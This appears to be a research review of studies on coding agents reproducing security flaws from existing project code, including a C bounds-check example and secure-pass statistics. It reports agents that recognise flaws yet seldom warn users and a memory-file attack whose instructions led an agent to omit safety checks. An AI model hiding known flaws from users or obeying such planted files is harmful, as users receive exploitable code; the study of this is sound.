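On average, good examples helped about as much as bad ones harmed. But GPT-5.6 Sol accounts for most of the average gain from good examples, and bad examples harmed GLM 5.3 about three times as much as good ones helped it.

The individual losses are also small. Each rate is based on 288 attempts, so a loss of 3.4 points is about ten attempts, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. The gap of 7.8 points is harder to attribute to chance. The effects also grew when the project had five neighbours instead of one, as we would expect if the agents were learning from them.

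The agents seem to have picked up particular patterns rather than become careless in general. When the neighbours had only flaws that couldn't occur in the new application, the new application's security changed little, and not consistently for better or worse, even when the researchers told the agents to follow the neighbours' style. When the neighbours had only one kind of flaw, the new code mostly gained flaws of that kind. The largest increases were in poorly protected passwords, access to files outside the permitted folder, and cross-site scripting. An old file with a fixed encryption key may therefore lead an agent to write another fixed key, but it probably won't make the agent's database queries less safe.

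### A missing bounds check in real C code

The other experiment used real projects in C and C++, where the agent had to understand the existing code to complete the task. Sun and colleagues started from CyberGym, a collection of 1,507 real vulnerabilities, each with a fix and an input that triggers the flaw. They looked for vulnerabilities that were fixed by changing only one function, in projects with similar code elsewhere. They reviewed about 50 candidates by hand and kept 20, from five projects.

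In each task, the researchers removed the code that the fix had changed and asked the agent to write it again from a short description. They used two versions of each project, the original and one in which they had edited the similar code by hand to add or remove the protection. They checked that these edits neither removed the original vulnerability nor gave the exploit another way to work.

One task comes from OpenSC, a program for using smart cards. The agent has to write code that works out where to store a new file on one brand of card. The code copies the path of the parent folder into a list of fixed length, then adds two more bytes to identify the file. Another file in the project does the same thing for a different brand. Its secure version looks roughly like this:

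```c
*path = parent_path;
if (path->len >= SC_MAX_PATH_SIZE - 2)
    return SC_ERROR_INTERNAL;
path->value[path->len++] = id / 256;
path->value[path->len++] = id % 256;
```

The `if` statement is a bounds check, which stops the function when there isn't enough room for two more bytes. Without it, a long parent path makes the last two lines write past the end of the list, into memory used for something else. In the insecure version of the project, the researchers removed this check from the other brand's file.

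GPT-5.6 Sol found that file in both versions. When the file included the check, the model wrote that it would copy the block word for word, and the exploit failed. When the check was missing, the model copied the pattern without it, and the exploit crashed the program. In both runs, the security of its code depended on what it copied, and nothing in its messages suggests that it considered the length of the path.

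All five agents in this experiment had lower secure-pass rates when the similar code was insecure, including those using the newest models in the test, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The drop ranged from 25 to 49 percentage points and averaged 35.4. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%.

Each agent made five attempts at each task, or 100 in each context, but repeated attempts at one task tend to give similar results. Even if we count each task only once, GPT-5.6 Sol fell from roughly 18 successes in 20 to 8 in 20, which is very unlikely by chance (p of about 0.002). The smallest gap might not pass such a strict test.

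The removed code depended on the rest of the project, so Sun and colleagues couldn't create a version without any related code. We therefore can't tell how much of the 35.4 points is harm from bad examples and how much is help from good ones.

### Why the gap was so much larger in C

Sun and colleagues attribute the difference between 7.8 and 35.4 points to how much the agents relied on the existing code. An agent can write TemplateForge without reading any of the code around it, and some agents may have done so. In OpenSC, an agent has to read nearby code to learn how the project represents a path.

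The average effect in daily work is likely to be smaller than 35 points. All 20 C and C++ tasks had similar code elsewhere in the project that could serve as a model for the missing part, and many ordinary tasks have nothing so close. In the retrieval experiments, an example also seemed to have more influence when it closely matched the request.

Another study from November 2026 found a smaller effect in the same direction. Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A.S.E 2.0*, built 145 tasks in seven programming languages from real vulnerabilities in 51 projects. They removed the code at the site of each vulnerability and asked a model to rewrite it, controlling what else was in its context. Each task had an exploit and tests of whether the code worked.

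For 74 of the tasks, the project contained similar code with the same weakness. Adding one such example to the context raised the share of working but exploitable code by 6.3 percentage points, even though the context also showed the correct protection. Irrelevant code of the same length raised it by only 0.6 points, so most of the increase came from the flaw in the example rather than the extra text.

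The 6.3 points and Sun and colleagues' 35.4 measure the effects of different changes. Yu and colleagues left the correct protection in the context and added a bad example beside it. In OpenSC, removing the bounds check both created the bad example and took away the good one. When Yu and colleagues tested the loss of good examples separately, the secure-pass rate fell by 4 to 8 points, depending on the kind of protection they withheld. Their models also had less room to get worse, because they wrote working and secure code in only 12.6% of attempts when given just the unfinished file.

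Some of these tasks were hard because the right protection was specific to the project. OpenEMR, a program for medical records, once let any logged-in user amend a patient's record. The correct permission check appeared in another file, while similar pages nearby had no check. Models that saw only the unfinished file never wrote a secure version in 18 attempts. When the researchers gave them exactly the relevant protection and the path an attack would take, 12 of 18 attempts were secure. Search methods that looked for similar code mostly found the unprotected pages, so they led to at most 3 secure attempts in 18.

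Yu and colleagues also recorded what three agents read when they were free to explore. The agents saw the relevant protection in only 27 to 36% of runs. On tasks where the project contained an insecure example, they saw such an example in 43 to 51% of runs. About 71% of their searches were for things such as a file format or a function, and only 9% mentioned security. Agents wrote working but exploitable code in 62% of the runs where they had seen an insecure example, compared with 48% of the runs where they hadn't. The agents chose what to read, so some of this difference may come from the tasks rather than the examples.

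Most of the insecure code in this study was not a close copy of a bad example. In the experiments with a controlled context, an automatic check found that 19% of the working but exploitable code closely resembled one. In 44% of that code, the model had never been shown the protection it needed.

Agents also often write insecure code when they have no bad example to copy. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, gave six agents 450 tasks based on real vulnerabilities, some asking for a single function and others for much of a project's source code. The best agent wrote code that both worked and was secure in 25.1% of tasks. Security was no worse when the agents had to write more of the project, but the researchers did not measure how secure the rest of the project's code was.

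### Instructions to follow the style, take care or write secure code

Developers often want new code to look like the rest of the project, and many tell agents to match it. Sun and colleagues tested the effect of adding this instruction to the request. They also tried warning the agents not to bring in bugs from existing code and, separately, reminding them to follow good security practice.

| Addition to the request | Gap between secure and insecure contexts in C and C++, across the five agents |
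|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the project's structure and style | 39 to 55 points |
| Take care with existing code, or follow good security practice | 11 to 32 points |

Asking agents to follow the project's style widened the gap for every agent. In the web applications, it increased both the benefit of secure neighbouring code and the harm from insecure neighbouring code. GLM 5.3's loss from insecure neighbours rose from 4.5 to 9.0 points. This may be partly because the instruction told agents to explore the neighbouring applications, which they could otherwise ignore.

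The warning about existing code narrowed the gap in C and C++ for all five agents, but its results for web applications were mixed. Compared with no instruction, it removed the harm from insecure nearby code for Claude Opus 5, reduced it for GLM 5.3 and made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also made secure nearby code less helpful than when agents followed the project's style. Sun and colleagues conclude that the agents relied less on all existing code, not just the insecure parts. A developer whose project is mostly safe may therefore lose some of the benefit of its secure code by adding this warning.

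The security reminder substantially raised the secure-pass rate for web applications, even in projects without neighbours. In the C and C++ tasks, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate to 100% in the secure context and from 42% to 68% in the insecure one, where about a third of the attempts still failed.

Other studies found less benefit from a reminder. For Yu and colleagues' models, it raised the secure-pass rate by only 1.3 points. It also lowered the share of working code by 1.8 points, because some of the code rejected harmless input. *PRECEPT* (2026) tested a library of security advice that an agent builds up from earlier tasks. On feature requests in real Python projects, no version of the library made the code significantly more secure than giving no advice did. Only 10.5 to 13.5% of the working code was secure, compared with 81.3 to 98.5% in a set of standalone problems.

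These results are compatible if a reminder mainly prompts a model to use defences it has already learned. Current models have learned how to check the length of a list or protect a database query, but training alone can't teach them which permission OpenEMR requires for amending a record, and a general reminder doesn't include that information. About half of the test tasks in *PRECEPT* depended on this kind of project-specific knowledge. To write secure code for such tasks, an agent has to find the project's own protections, and the agents in Yu and colleagues' study rarely searched for them.

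### Recognising a flaw after writing it

GPT-5.6 Sol left out a bounds check that a competent C programmer would recognise as necessary. Sun and colleagues wanted to know whether agents write such code because they don't understand the danger. They took C and C++ code in which three agents had reproduced the original vulnerability and asked each agent, in the same conversation where it had written the code, to review its work for bugs.

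On average, the agents identified the exact flaw in 69.9% of cases (64.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, 69.7% for GLM 5.3 and 75.8% for GPT-6 Astra). Vague warnings and unrelated bugs did not count. In most cases, then, the agent knew enough to spot the flaw but had not used that knowledge while writing the code.

The agents seldom mentioned the vulnerability without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user about it in the final message of only 11.8% of its flawed attempts. The rate was 5.9% for Claude Opus 5 and zero for the other three agents.

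Models sometimes show the same knowledge in the code they write. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) describes a model that wrote insecure code and added a comment calling it "HIGHLY insecure in a real application". Deng and colleagues' agents also noted some risks that they left in place.

A similar gap between recognising and avoiding a flaw appeared in Acar's experiment, where some developers pasted code they knew was a bad idea. Those developers had a time limit and could explain their decision. The agents had up to 30 minutes for each C or C++ task, and many could probably have added the missing check in one line. Perhaps they treated the existing code as already reviewed. They may also have concentrated on making the new code fit, since they were asked for working code with no mention of security.

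If agents can find most of their own flaws, they could review their code before they finish. Sun and colleagues suggest this, but they did not test whether the agents would then fix the code correctly. Their question may also have made the task easier than an ordinary review, because they asked it only about code they knew was flawed. An agent that always answered yes and listed every missing check would have scored well. Asking about secure code too would have shown how often agents report problems that don't exist.

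Reviews helped less in other experiments. Telling Deng and colleagues' agents to review their changes had little effect, though a separate security review helped more in Kabanov's tests. The type of flaw probably explains some of the difference. A missing bounds check is visible in the code under review, while many of the flaws in Deng and colleagues' experiments were missing protections that nobody had asked for.

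### Whether agents' explanations reveal the cause

In a separate copy of each conversation, Sun and colleagues asked the agents why they had written the code as they did. In 76.5% of cases, the agent said it had followed another part of the project, and the part it named had a similar flaw. This rate ranged from 75.0% to 78.8% across the three agents.

The agents' explanations after the event are only weak evidence that they copied the flaw. The files an agent had read were still in the conversation, so it could see that its code resembled one of them and give that as the reason, even if it would have forgotten the check anyway. Developers' accounts of their own choices have a similar weakness.

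The comparison between contexts is much better evidence, because the task and instructions were the same and only the related code changed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 9% of attempts in the secure context and 58% in the insecure one. The related code can therefore account for up to 49 of every 58 failures in the insecure context, or 84%. GPT-5.6 Sol was not among the agents asked for an explanation, but the 84% figure suggests that the others' 76.5% is at least believable as an average. It doesn't show that any particular explanation is true.

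The OpenSC example gives better evidence for a single run, though it still relies on the agent's own account. Before writing the code, GPT-5.6 Sol named the neighbouring file and said it would apply the same logic, and the code it then wrote matched.

Another experiment shows how little a reader may learn about a single piece of code from an agent's statements. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) ran three agents on 36 tasks with and without a file of project instructions that presented safety checks in C and C++ as bad engineering. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mentioned the file in about two-thirds of its final messages. In one, it wrote that it had "added no extra null or bounds checks" because the instructions called for none, and warned that malformed input could still cause a fault.

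Yet the files had no clear effect on security overall. The share of secure code changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, depending on the agent and the wording. In 18 sessions, the agent described the file as an attack in its reasoning. Compared with the same task without the file, security was worse in three of those sessions and better in two. An agent could therefore cite the file even if it hadn't changed the result, or reject the file and still write insecure code.

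### Limits of the C and C++ experiment

The 20 C and C++ tasks come from only five projects, with 16 from FFmpeg, Ghostscript and OpenSC. All the flaws involve memory, so the result may not apply to encryption or certificate checks. The empty TrustManager resembles the OpenSC flaw in that both are missing checks that leave the program working in normal use, but Sun and colleagues did not test any flaws in certificate checks.

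Their hand-edited projects were also more consistent than many real ones. A real project may do the same thing safely in one place and unsafely in another, and the result then depends on which example the agent finds. Yu and colleagues used projects from before the vulnerability was fixed, and these contained both safe and unsafe examples. Even there, the agents found insecure examples more often than the right protection.

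The secure-pass rate for C and C++ also reflects problems other than security. An attempt failed if the project didn't build or the agent ran out of time, even if the code wasn't vulnerable. These failures would exaggerate the gap if they were more common in the insecure context, though there is no obvious reason why they should be. The researchers also didn't test whether the new code did what the description asked, so code that built but did nothing useful could have passed, as long as the exploit didn't crash it.

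The agents had no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to download the project's original source code in half of its runs and failed every time. With a connection, it might have found the corrected version, or an old copy with the flaw. Some models may also have seen the projects in training. In 64% of its runs, GLM 5.3's reasoning included a statement about remembering the original code, though nobody could check which version it remembered. If the models did know the corrected code, that knowledge wasn't enough to protect them from bad examples.

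Sun and colleagues worry that copied flaws could build up, because each new copy becomes another example for the next agent. Their experiments cover only one contribution and can't show how quickly this would happen. The buildup might slow within a long session. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), agents read 83.6% of the relevant existing code for the first request in a series but only 35.4% by the fifth. Reading less gives agents fewer chances to copy flaws, but they will also miss the existing code's protections.

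### From repository code to documentation

None of these experiments changed the security of an example on a documentation page, so it isn't clear how far the results apply to such examples. The independent web applications are the closest comparison. Like a tutorial, they were complete examples that the agent could consult or ignore, and their effect was small. But an agent usually opens a documentation page because it needs a particular function, and the example on that page may fit the task as closely as the neighbouring file did in OpenSC. If so, we expect a larger effect.

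Agents may also trust existing code and documentation for different reasons. Existing code shows how the project does things, and in most of their explanations the agents cited consistency with it. An agent doesn't need to match the style of a documentation page, but it may assume that the library's developers have checked their own example. Either reason could lead it to copy a flaw, but the remedies might differ. For instance, a warning about bugs in existing code might not help an agent that is copying from an official page.

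Researchers could adapt Sun and colleagues' method by giving agents a page with a safe example, the same page with an unsafe one, or no page. They would need to run each task several times. Santos de Moura and colleagues ran each version only once, and in about one comparison in seven, the code was secure only with the added file (15 cases) or only without it (15 cases), an even split that we would expect from chance.
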